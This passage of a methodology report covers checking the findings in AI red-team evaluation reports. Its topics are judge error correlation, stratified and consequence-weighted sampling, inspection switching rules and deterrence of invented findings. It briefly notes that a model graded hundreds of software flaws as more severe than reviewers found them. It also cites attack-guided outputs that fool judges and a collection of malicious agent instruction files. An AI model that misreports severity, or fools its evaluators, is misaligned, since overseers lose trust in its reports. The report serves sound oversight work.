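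The high values of s in the last two rows come mostly from the easy refusals, and s would be lower on a list of reported findings. Wan and colleagues also relied on one person's labels, and some of the HarmBench classifier's misses come from a different definition of misinformation. Even so, r is well above zero for every judge in the table. A commissioner that used only JADES to make the checks in the 51-check plan would reject a flawless report almost 99 percent of the time.

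### When two judges share a mistake

An evaluator that uses an automated judge reports the outputs that its judge counted as failures. If the commissioner re-scores them with the same judge, it will get the same verdict nearly every time, whether or not the finding is valid. The few reversals will come from the judge's inconsistency. Suppose the judge reverses its verdict on 5 percent of valid findings and 5 percent of invalid ones. Both s and r are then 5 percent, and 5 percent of checks fail on average, however many findings are invalid. The correction formula can't help, because s − r is zero.

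A shared test harness causes the same problem, because a rerun repeats any fault in it. If the two runs agree, that rules out only a chance result.

Using a different AI model as the judge helps less than it seems to. If two judges are each wrong on 10 percent of outputs and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1 percent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated such errors are by asking models which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, the two judges in the example would both be wrong on about 6 percent of outputs.

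Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the actual number of judges. By this measure, the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models, with an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5.

Researchers disagree about whether checking with another company's model helps much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation within one company as between companies. The correlation was much lower between leading models and smaller open ones, at 0.07, but the smaller models were also wrong more often. Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*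 (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of one specialised decision model's confident errors.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that AI judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. Three judges were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall, but only 17 to 30 percent of the time on outputs that all the other judges had misjudged. A commissioner that has used one AI judge should therefore pay for a different kind of evidence, such as a qualified person's review or a direct test of whether a protected record changed, before paying for more AI judges. People have blind spots too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program may judge code well but accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country.

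### Rules, blinding and disputes

The evaluator and commissioner have to specify in their scoring rule, before testing, whether the model fails whenever it tries to comply or only when its help would work. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted attempts to comply, so they would have marked the useless alarm instructions as harmful. The rule also needs a cutoff if the judge gives a score. In Wan and colleagues' study, the same scores from 1 to 5 gave a success rate of 4.6 percent when the cutoff was 3 and 1.3 percent when it was 5. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

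A fixed rule also makes a judge more consistent. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges set the difficulty of 378 actions in a simulated crisis, then ran the same judges again with the same dice rolls. The second run changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when the judges could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when they set the difficulty freely. The experiment measured consistency rather than accuracy, and grading a red-team finding is a somewhat different task. Epstein also recommends that judges record a reason for each ruling, which gives the parties something specific to dispute.

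In blind re-scoring, the commissioner should hide the severity grade and the finder's identity as well as the evaluator's verdict. If every item in the batch is a reported failure, the scorer can still guess the expected answer, so the commissioner should mix in outputs that the evaluator counted as safe, along with the planted cases. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording whether reviewers knew which attack or model they were looking at. They also advise using a different judge for the final scoring from the one that guided the attack, since an attacker that searches for high scores may find outputs that fool the judge. Even a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs has about a 40 percent chance of flagging at least one of 50 such outputs, if its errors are independent.

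When a finding fails its check, the commissioner should send the evaluator the new output, the verdict and the reason, and give it a fixed time to respond. If the two still disagree, a third judge whom both accepted before testing can decide from the evidence without knowing which side gave which verdict. The possible rulings should include "unresolved" and "the rule is unclear". If the rule was unclear, the parties can rewrite it for the next report, but changing it for this one would let whoever argues better redefine what counts as a failure. The commissioner should keep both the original and final verdicts so it can see how often its first check was wrong.

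An evaluator will contest the findings that failed but has no reason to question those that passed. In the example with 80 checks, a perfect dispute process would restore the seven true findings that wrongly failed, leaving nine failures, or 11 percent. The actual invalid share is 14 percent because two invalid findings passed unchallenged. The commissioner can correct this by sending a random sample of the passed findings to the same third judge.

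## How should the sample be drawn when findings differ?

A commissioner also has to choose which findings to check. The sampling plans so far treated findings as interchangeable, so a false report of bomb-making instructions counted the same as a false report of a rude answer. They also didn't account for the fact that 30 findings could be 30 wordings of one attack. For simplicity, the figures below again assume that every check gives the right answer.

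### Checking the gravest findings in full

Stratified sampling means dividing a list into classes, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Financial auditors use it because a few large invoices often matter more than thousands of small ones. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish audit regulator IAASA, gives the example of an account in which 20 percent of the items make up 90 percent of the value.

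Some items are too important to leave to sampling. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American audit sampling standard, auditors examine every item for which they think no sampling risk is justified, such as one where a single error could exceed the total error they can tolerate, and sample only from the rest. For a commissioner, such an item would be a finding that could decide a release on its own.

Suppose a report of 200 findings has 12 graded critical, 68 serious and 120 minor. The commissioner can't tolerate even one invalid critical finding, so it checks all 12. In the other classes, it wants a 95 percent chance of catching the problem if 4 serious findings (6 percent) or 18 minor ones (15 percent) are invalid. If it checks 36 of the serious findings, the chance that all four invalid ones are among the 32 it leaves out is

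(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) / (68 × 67 × 66 × 65) = 4.4 percent

With 35 checks, the chance would be just over 5 percent. The same finite-batch formula gives 18 checks for the minor findings. The plan therefore takes 66 checks, or 33 percent of the findings in the report. The table compares this plan with a random draw of 66 findings from the whole list.

| Class | Findings | Checked | Invalid findings to catch | Chance under this plan | Chance with a simple random 66 |
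|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12 | 12 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| Serious | 68 | 36 | 4 | 96% | 80% |
| Minor | 120 | 18 | 18 | 96% | over 99.9% |

The simple random sample would include, on average, 4 critical findings, 22 serious ones and 40 minor ones, so most of the re-verification effort would go to the findings that matter least. The commissioner would have to draw 105 findings at random to match the stratified plan on serious findings. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single invalid critical finding, it would have to draw 190.

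In exchange, the stratified plan gives weaker protection against invalid minor findings. If ten minor findings are invalid, it misses all ten 18 percent of the time, while the simple random sample does so less than 2 percent of the time.

A failure in one class also doesn't affect the others. If the minor sample contains an invalid finding, the commissioner can return the minor findings to the evaluator and still rely on the serious ones. This is useful because a plan that allows no invalid findings will often fail a good class. If three of the 120 minor findings are invalid, the sample fails 39 percent of the time. Checking 27 findings and allowing one to be invalid reduces that to 13 percent, while giving about the same protection against a class with 18 invalid findings.

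### Adding the classes back together

The commissioner can't simply pool the results, because it checked the classes at different rates. IAASA requires auditors to project the errors in each stratum separately and then combine the projections. Suppose the commissioner finds one invalid critical finding, two invalid serious ones and three invalid minor ones. The best estimate for the whole report is

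1 + 2 × (68/36) + 3 × (120/18) = about 25 invalid findings

An estimated 12 percent of the report's findings are invalid. Dividing the six invalid findings by the 66 checks would give 9 percent, which is too low because the commissioner checked few of the minor findings, where most of the errors were.

If the main aim is to estimate the overall invalid rate, it works better to divide the checks in proportion to the number of findings at each severity level. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers to benchmark questions by the model's stated confidence and used 200 human labels to estimate its accuracy. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when larger groups got proportionally more. The theoretically best division, which requires knowing the answers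 in advance, had an error of 2.41 points. A commissioner with 66 checks would therefore check about 4 critical findings, 22 serious ones and 40 minor ones, which is also what a simple random sample gives on average. The commissioner would then be relying on most of the critical findings without having checked them, so few commissioners should want this division.

The commissioner can also define classes by how far they trust an automated judge on each kind of finding. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers having people review fewer of the cases where an AI judge predicts human ratings well and more of those where it predicts them badly. This reduced the human reviews needed by up to 12.9 percent, and only when the judge was far better on one class than on the other. That reduction is too small to justify an elaborate scheme for a report of 200 findings.

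### Drawing in proportion to consequence

Severity classes are crude, since the worst finding classed as serious may be almost critical. Auditors can avoid fixed classes with monetary-unit sampling. They pick dollars at random from an account and examine the invoice that contains each one, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a $1,000 invoice. IAASA notes that this method directs effort to larger items and can reduce the sample size.

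A commissioner can replace dollars with points that reflect the harm of relying on an invalid finding. Suppose it gives each critical finding 100 points, each serious one 10 and each minor one 1. If it plans 66 checks and uses 12 to cover every critical finding, it has 54 left for the other findings, which total 800 points. That works out to one check for every 14.8 points. A serious finding then has a 68 percent chance of selection and a minor one about 7 percent, so the commissioner checks about 46 serious findings and 8 minor ones.

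If all of these are valid, the commissioner can be 95 percent confident that the invalid findings in the two lower classes carry no more than about 44 points in total (3 × 14.8). That could be four serious findings or 44 minor ones. This limits total harm, which is closer to what the commissioner cares about than the number of errors. But if 18 minor findings were invalid, eight checks would find none of them 26 percent of the time, so the method suits only a commissioner who thinks a minor error does a tenth of the harm of a serious one.

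The points given to a finding are a guess, unlike the amount printed on an invoice. The method also works best when the recorded amounts are too high, because an invoice entered at too low a value is less likely to be drawn. Likewise, a finding given too few points will probably escape checking.

To estimate the invalid rate from such a sample, the commissioner has to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. A minor finding with a 7 percent chance stands for about 15 findings, so one unlucky draw can shift the estimate a lot. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses classes to protect against badly calibrated scores and weights the draws within each class toward likely errors.

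### The evaluator's grades need checking too

Both methods depend on severity grades, which usually come from the evaluator. The largest public comparison of such grades comes from software security, in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reports on a programme that uses Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model had graded high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 percent) as real flaws but only 1,094 (62.4 percent) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of 493 real flaws.

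The software's maintainers rated fewer findings as serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the grades for published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude graded 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers graded 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, but the records are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

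Inflated grades waste checks on findings that didn't need them. Grades that are too low are more dangerous, but these comparisons provide little evidence about them because most of the findings compared had high grades. Under the 66-check plan, a critical finding that the evaluator labelled minor has only a 15 percent chance of being drawn. The random draw from the minor class would probably reveal widespread undergrading but would usually miss a single undergraded finding.

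The commissioner should therefore read all 120 minor findings and assign its own grades before it draws the sample. A reviewer can often see from the description that a "minor" data leak exposes passwords. Reviewers should grade the 18 sampled findings again when they check them. If even one is critical, the commissioner has reason to regrade the whole class more carefully. The commissioner should also keep the original grades. Anthropic (2026) records the grades of the model, the security firm and the maintainer separately on its disclosure dashboard, which made Garrity's comparison possible.

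An experiment with outsourced training shows the danger of choosing every check based on the other party's records. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies a client that pays a provider to fine-tune a model and then audits a sample of the training steps. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual they look in the provider's logs, then directs up to 80 percent of its checks to the most suspicious 15 percent of steps and draws the rest at random from all the remaining steps.

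The researchers tampered with five of 100 steps and calculated how many checks would give a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of them. When they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, two of the five were in the suspicious group. The auditor needed 12 checks instead of the 37 needed with a uniform random draw, and the median audit took 49 percent less time. When they skipped the model updates instead, none of the five looked suspicious. The auditor then needed 46 checks, including 15 on suspicious steps that had not been tampered with, and the audit took 38 percent longer than with a uniform draw.

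Xia and colleagues set these budgets knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Even so, the skipped updates show why some checks must go to findings that look unimportant. In their scheme, the provider must also seal its records before the auditor draws the sample. A commissioner can do the same by accepting a final list of findings and their grades before generating any random numbers.

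### When ten findings are worth little more than one

A finding family is a group of findings that share an attack method, template or cause, and so tend to be all valid or all invalid. The commissioner can find many families by comparing the texts. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious instruction files for AI agents, distinguishes identical files, files that match after minor text clean-up, and files that share a structural template. Exact duplicates made up 852 records, or 10.1 percent of the main collection, and the largest group of identical files had 54 members. The commissioner can merge identical findings into one entry, but findings from a shared template may still differ in validity.

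Correlation measures how strongly findings in the same family tend to be valid or invalid together. It is the share of the total variation that lies between families, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). A correlation of 0 means that belonging to the same family makes no difference, and 1 means that every finding in a family has the same validity.

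Suppose the commissioner scores each invalid finding 1 and each valid one 0, and the scores have variance v. The average of m independent scores has variance v/m. If the m findings come from one family with correlation ρ, each finding contributes v to the variance of the total, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

[mv + m(m − 1)ρv] / m² = (v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

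The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which the family inflates the variance. Ten findings with a correlation of 0.9 have a design effect of 9.1, so they carry as much information as 10/9.1, or 1.1, independent findings. The equivalent number is 1.8 at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.6 at 0.2. When families differ in size, m is usually their average size, though this can badly understate the design effect if one family contains most of the findings.

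Measured correlations in AI data vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 5,180 questions about machine maintenance from 118 expert rules. The correlation between answers to questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, so the 5,180 questions were worth about 130 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones. Repeated verdicts on the same item can be nearly redundant. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten AI ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

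The effect can also be small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions made error margins about three times as wide on one reading test but only 10 percent wider on another. None of these studies measured whether invalid red-team findings cluster in families, so a commissioner has to estimate the correlation from its own checks.

A simple random sample of individual findings works just as well when the findings come in families. If one faulty template produced ten invalid findings out of 200, a random sample of 51 will miss all ten only 4.9 percent of the time, because the formula doesn't depend on why the findings are invalid. The design effect matters when the commissioner saves money by checking several findings from the same family, or when it counts confirmed findings as separate evidence about the model. Kaur (2026) gives an extreme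 case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last response, has run only one trial.

### How many to check in each family

Checking several findings from one family often takes less work than checking the same number from different families, because a tester has to rebuild the harness and learn the attack only once. Survey designers face the same choice when they send interviewers to distant villages, where they can interview a few people in each of many villages or more people in each of fewer villages. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, derive the best number of interviews per village.

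Let c1 be the cost of starting on a family and c2 the cost of checking each finding in it. Checking m findings in each of f families costs f × (c1 + m × c2), and the variance of the result is proportional to [1 + (m − 1)ρ]/(f × m). The best m makes the product of cost and variance as small as possible. Multiplying the two and removing f leaves

c1(1 − ρ)/m + c2ρm + terms that don't depend on m

The first part shrinks as m grows and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

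m = √[(c1/c2) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If it costs $900 to start on a family and $100 to check each finding, and the correlation between findings in the same family is 0.2, the best number to check per family is √(9 × 4), or 6. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 1, because a second finding from the same family would add almost no information.

Suppose the 120 minor findings in the 200-finding report come from 12 templates, with ten findings each. A simple random sample of 18 findings would cover about ten templates and cost around $10,600 to check. If the commissioner instead chooses templates at random and checks six findings from each, the design effect is 2, so it would need 36 findings from six templates to get as much information as from 18 independent findings. Checking those 36 would cost $9,000.

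Kaur warns that dividing by the design effect gives only a rough guide to the chance of a clean sample. A better method is the beta-binomial model, which lets each template's invalid rate vary around the average. With an average of 15 percent and a correlation of 0.2, six findings from one template are all valid 53 percent of the time. The chance that six findings from each of five templates are all valid is 0.53^5, or about 4 percent. Checking these 30 findings is therefore enough, and it costs $7,500. The whole plan grows from 66 checks to 78 but costs about $3,100 less.

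This works only if the correlation is about 0.2. If each template is either entirely valid or entirely invalid, and two of the 12 are invalid, checking five templates would miss both about 32 percent of the time. The commissioner should then check one finding from each of nine templates, which costs $9,000 and catches at least one invalid template 95 percent of the time. If the commissioner doesn't know the correlation, it is safer to spread the checks over many templates.

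If one finding in a family proves invalid, the commissioner should check the others. IAASA suggests that auditors do the same when several errors share a feature, such as a location or product line, and adds that such errors may be intentional. An evaluator may reply that the invalid finding was a one-off. Auditors can accept that explanation only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made them highly certain that the error does not affect the remaining items.

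### Findings that nobody can rerun

Some of the sampled findings will be impossible to rerun. The developer may have withdrawn the model version, the evaluator may have run a months-long trial with human experts, or the work may be too dangerous to repeat. The commissioner can still collect other evidence, but that evidence leaves some questions open.

| Obstacle | Substitute evidence | What remains uncertain |
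|---|---|---|
| The model version is gone | Server logs, blind re-scoring of the saved output, and reruns on the closest surviving version | How often the original version failed |
| The finding comes from a trial with human participants | The raw data, a second analysis, and blind regrading of the participants' work | Whether other participants would get the same result |
| A full test would be hazardous | Independent expert readings and tests of harmless steps | Whether the complete procedure works |

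As with a replica, the commissioner learns more from a failure that recurs on a newer version than from one that doesn't, because the developer may have fixed the problem.

In financial audits, IAASA requires the auditor to count an item as an error if they can apply neither the planned test nor a suitable alternative, for instance because the documents are lost. The auditor may choose a replacement only when the test doesn't apply to the item, as with a properly cancelled cheque. PCAOB lets auditors leave missing items unexamined if counting them all as errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Auditors must also consider whether the reason the items are missing raises doubts about the company's honesty.

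A commissioner can adopt this rule as long as it counts the unresolved finding against the report without dismissing the finding itself. An unconfirmed finding of working nerve-agent instructions may still be true, and a temporary block may be worthwhile.

Suppose the commissioner draws 36 serious findings, confirms 33 by rerunning them, has good substitute evidence for two, leaves one unresolved for lack of such evidence, and finds none invalid. The summary should give all four numbers, because "no invalid findings in 36 checks" would be misleading. This plan allows no invalid findings, so the commissioner cannot accept the serious class while one finding is unresolved. The commissioner should look for more evidence or ask the evaluator for it.

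If the commissioner knows before the draw which findings it can't rerun, it can put them in their own group. With eight such findings among the 68, it would check 31 of the other 60 for the same 95 percent chance of catching at least one invalid finding if four are invalid. The conclusion would then cover only those 60, and the commissioner would assess the eight separately.

### Why easy findings make a bad sample

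A busy reviewer may replace a difficult finding with one that takes five minutes to check. The resulting sample provides little evidence about the difficult findings, however large it is. In Dang and colleagues' study, a reviewer who had tried only the software flaws that could be triggered by running code would have failed to reproduce 5 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for the whole sample.

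Reviewing the most severe findings first creates a similar problem if someone then applies the confirmation rate to the whole list. By 2 November 2026, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard and confirmed 94.2 percent of those they reviewed. The programme prioritises critical and high-severity findings, so this rate may not hold for the other 31,590. The confirmed findings also include real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubts an earlier version of the figure, partly because the maintainer of curl, a widely used program, confirmed only one of five reported vulnerabilities. But five reports about one program are no more representative than the firms' selection.

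Less obvious shortcuts can also bias a sample. IAASA warns auditors who select items without a formal method against "avoiding difficult to locate items" and against always choosing or avoiding the first or last entries on a page. Taking a block of consecutive items is rarely acceptable, because neighbouring items tend to be alike. In a red-team report sorted by attack method, 20 consecutive findings might all come from one family. If the evaluator listed ten variants of each template in the same order, a commissioner who took every tenth finding would check the same variant every time.

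The commissioner should therefore keep to the findings that the random draw selected. If it runs out of time, it should report the unchecked ones as unresolved.

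## How should checking respond to an evaluator's record and incentives?

A commissioner that hires the same evaluator repeatedly learns from each round of checks. If the first four reports held up well, the fifth may need less checking. But the evaluator also learns how closely the commissioner checks, and it can take advantage if the checks become light or predictable.

### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

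Manufacturers have formal rules for using a supplier's record. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), inspectors start every supplier on normal inspection. After bad results they move to tightened inspection, which uses a larger sample or allows fewer defects in the sample. After a long run of good results they may move to reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample. ISO 2859-1, the international standard that grew out of it, has similar rules, shown in the chart *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

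| Change | US military standard, 1989 | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections within five consecutive batches | The same |
| Tightened to normal | Five acceptances in a row | The same |
| Normal to reduced | At least ten acceptances in a row, few defects in those samples, steady production, and a decision that less inspection is desirable | A switching score of at least 30 |
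| Reduced to normal | One rejection, a borderline sample, irregular production or another good reason | One rejection |
| Stop sampling | Five rejections under tightened inspection | The same |

The ISO score starts at zero. If the plan allows at most one bad item in the sample, each accepted batch adds 2 points and a rejection resets the score, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. The supplier therefore needs 15 acceptances in a row to qualify for reduced inspection.

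For batches of 151 to 280 items and an acceptable average of 1 percent defective, the textbook gives a normal plan of 50 checks and a tightened plan of 80, each allowing one bad item. By the finite-batch formula, a 200-finding report with ten invalid findings would pass the normal plan 24 percent of the time and the tightened plan 4 percent of the time. The normal plan can be this lenient only because switching rules move inspectors to the tightened plan after poor results. An evaluator that put ten invalid findings in every report would be moved to the tightened plan after two or three reports on average. A commissioner that used the normal plan without the switching rules would keep accepting almost a quarter of those reports.

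Switching also gives the supplier a reason to improve. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the current edition, refers to the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejected batches.

These rules are hard for a commissioner to use, mainly because they assume a long series. If an evaluator delivers one report a quarter, 15 acceptances take almost four years, and by then the evaluator will be testing very different models. The quick switching scheme, which Romboski proposed in 1969, suits a shorter series better. The inspector tightens the plan after any rejection and returns to normal after any acceptance. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with 20 checks per batch, in which the normal plan allows one bad item and the tightened plan allows none.

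| Share of bad items | Accepted under the normal plan | Accepted under the tightened plan | Accepted with quick switching, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 67% | 92% |
| 8% | 52% | 19% | 28% |

Quick switching accepts nearly as many good batches as the normal plan and far fewer bad ones, with no extra checks.

A commissioner can adopt two other details from the military standards. The Department of Defense applied the switching rules to each class of defects separately, so a commissioner could tighten its checks on an evaluator's cyber findings and leave its checks on privacy findings unchanged. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, a later standard, tightened inspection ends only after five batches have been accepted and the supplier has corrected the cause of the defects.

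### Skipping whole batches

A buyer can go further and accept some batches without inspecting them. Harold Dodge introduced this method in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). In the common version, SkSP-2, the inspector tests every batch until a set number, such as six, pass in a row. The inspector then tests each batch with a fixed probability, such as 10 percent, and returns to testing every batch as soon as one fails.

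ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), a separate part of the standard, allows inspectors to skip inspections only for high-quality products from suppliers with satisfactory quality controls. The third edition of the main standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), added a procedure for switching to this practice.

*Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) simulated the method for ammunition factories, with settings of six batches and 10 percent. When quality was stable and good, there were no bad batches to catch, and the method cut testing by 87 percent. When quality drifted over time, it cut testing by 37 percent, and the share of bad batches accepted rose only from 16 to 20 percent. But when quality varied from batch to batch without any trend, that share rose from 30 to 80 percent, because past results did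 not predict the next one.

Red-team reports are probably closer to the erratic case, since each may involve a different model, method and team. Boarnet and Powell also advise against any skipping if accepting more bad batches could seriously harm the product's users. If an evaluator has a good record, a commissioner could reasonably skip checking the minor findings in some of its reports, but it should not skip checking a whole report that might contain a critical finding.

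### Updating the estimate after each report

Instead of waiting for a run of acceptances, a commissioner can update its estimate of the evaluator's invalid rate after every report. The simplest method keeps two counts, one for invalid findings and one for valid findings. To express the starting guess of 10 percent, the commissioner can begin with counts of 1 and 9, which give the guess as much weight as ten checks. It then adds the results of each random sample, and the estimate is

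invalid count / (invalid count + valid count)

In the following illustration, the commissioner checks 40 findings from each report.

| After | Invalid in this sample | Invalid count | Valid count | Estimated invalid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | – | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Report 1 | 1 | 2 | 48 | 4.0% |
| Report 2 | 0 | 2 | 88 | 2.2% |
| Report 3 | 1 | 3 | 127 | 2.3% |
| Report 4 | 6 | 9 | 161 | 5.3% |

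This is a Bayesian update with a beta distribution, which also shows how certain the estimate is. After the third report, the invalid rate has about a 1 percent chance of exceeding 6.25 percent, the break-even rate for a $500 check and an $8,000 mistake. The commissioner could then check fewer findings, but it should not stop checking. If the invalid rate jumped to 20 percent, 14 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one invalid finding.

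Only results from random samples belong in these counts. Including findings that the commissioner checked because they looked suspicious would make the evaluator look worse than it is.

### When an old record stops being informative

The fourth report in the table had six invalid findings in 40, or 15 percent, yet the estimate is only 5.3 percent. That estimate is below the break-even rate, so under Deming's rule the commissioner would rely on the unchecked findings. This may be right if nothing changed and the fourth sample was unlucky. But if the evaluator had hired a new team before the fourth report, the commissioner might give the first three samples only a fifth of their weight. Their 2 invalid and 118 valid findings would count as 0.4 and 23.6, and the estimate after the fourth report would be 7.4/74, or 10 percent. Under the same rule, the commissioner would then check everything.

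Industrial standards contain a similar restriction. ISO intends its scheme for one producer using one production process, and buyers have to apply it separately to each process. The 1989 military standard also allowed reduced inspection only when production was steady.

For an evaluator, the following changes are the most important:

- **A new model.** A judge that was accurate on one model's answers may be much less accurate on another's, as Fiedler found.
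- **New staff.** The record belongs to the people who did the work. The commissioner should ask who tested what, and keep counts for each team if the evaluator will tell it.
- **A new type of test.** An evaluator that writes good single-turn prompts may have little experience in building a sealed environment for an agent.
- **More automated testing.** When testers write each attack by hand, their mistakes are often unrelated. A faulty template or automated judge can produce dozens of invalid findings at once.

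Automation may also reduce errors, for example by saving every transcript. The commissioner discounts the record because it is now less sure how reliable the evaluator's work is, even if it has no reason to expect worse work. The size of the discount is a judgement, and a fifth is only an example. If the evaluator changed both its team and its methods, the commissioner could reasonably start again from the 10 percent guess.

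Even without an obvious change, old results gradually become less informative. Boarnet and Powell multiply their earlier counts by 0.8 for each new batch, so a result loses about half its weight after three batches. They do this for skipped batches too, so their confidence falls until they start testing again.

### What it takes to deter an invented finding

All of these methods treat invalid findings as accidents, but an evaluator may also have reasons to mislead. An evaluator paid per finding may pad the report with weak or invented ones. If critical findings attract attention, the evaluator may inflate severity. If it wants another contract from a developer that dislikes bad news, it may soften its results. The formulas for random sampling still give the chance of drawing an invalid finding, but they can't predict how many findings an evaluator will invent or how well it will disguise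 them.

Suppose inventing a finding earns the evaluator g if nobody notices. If the commissioner detects the invention, the evaluator loses that payment and also suffers a penalty F, such as a fine or the loss of future work. If the chance of detection is d, the evaluator gains g with probability 1 − d and loses F with probability d. Inventing the finding doesn't pay if

d × F > (1 − d) × g

which rearranges to

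d > g / (g + F)

If an evaluator gains $2,000 by inventing a finding and faces a $20,000 penalty if caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 2,000/22,000, or about 9 percent, to deter it. In a 200-finding report, 19 random checks are enough if checking an invented finding always exposes it. Deterrence takes far fewer checks than the 51 needed to catch a report with ten invalid findings, because the evaluator only has to expect a loss.

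Few checks would expose every invented finding, so d is the chance of selecting the finding multiplied by the chance that the check exposes it. If a check has an 80 percent chance of exposing an invented finding, the commissioner has to select more than 11.4 percent of the findings, or 23 of the 200. But an evaluator that intends to cheat will invent something hard to disprove, such as a failure that supposedly appeared once in 200 attempts. If rerunning the test has only a 10 percent chance of exposing that invention, the commissioner would have to rerun 91 percent of the list. Where the developer's server logs exist, matching every finding against them is a much better deterrent, since it covers the whole list.

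The contract also has to cover repeated cheating. If an evaluator invents ten findings and each has a 9.1 percent chance of detection, the commissioner has about a 61 percent chance of detecting at least one. If the evaluator pays only a single $20,000 penalty when caught and still collects for the undetected inventions, it gains about $5,900 on average. The commissioner can prevent this by withholding payment for the whole report after one proven invention, or by then checking all the other findings and charging a penalty for each invention.

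Penalties should apply only to proven dishonesty. An honest evaluator with a 10 percent invalid rate would have about two invalid findings among 19 checks. If each carried a $20,000 penalty, the evaluator would lose about $38,000 per report and would probably stop reporting true failures that it couldn't fully substantiate. A missing log entry or an altered transcript is good evidence that a finding was invented, but a wrong judgement usually isn't. Inflated severity is harder to punish because the parties can honestly disagree about how severe a finding is, so it makes more sense to pay the same for minor and critical findings.

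### Why the evaluator should not know what comes next

A 10 percent checking rate deters an evaluator only if every finding has a chance of being selected. If the commissioner always checks the ten most serious findings, the evaluator can safely invent a minor one. If the commissioner chooses the sample before delivery and the list leaks, the evaluator can put invented findings outside the sample, where the checks have no chance of detecting them.

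Drawing the sample only after accepting the final list, as in Xia and colleagues' scheme, prevents this. The commissioner can announce the checking rate, since the evaluator must know the risk to be deterred by it, but should keep the selection secret until the evaluator can no longer change anything. The evaluator also needs protection, because a commissioner could deliberately pick unwelcome findings and claim the choice was random. Each side can send the other a sealed number before delivery, and they can add the two numbers to get the seed for the draw, so that neither side can control the result alone.

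### An experiment with environmental auditors

The best evidence on how incentives affect outside testers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories choose and pay the auditors. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, which is less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take any.

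Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They included 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for the new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
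- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the probability, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those factories, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay, so the researchers could compare both groups with independent measurements.

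| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

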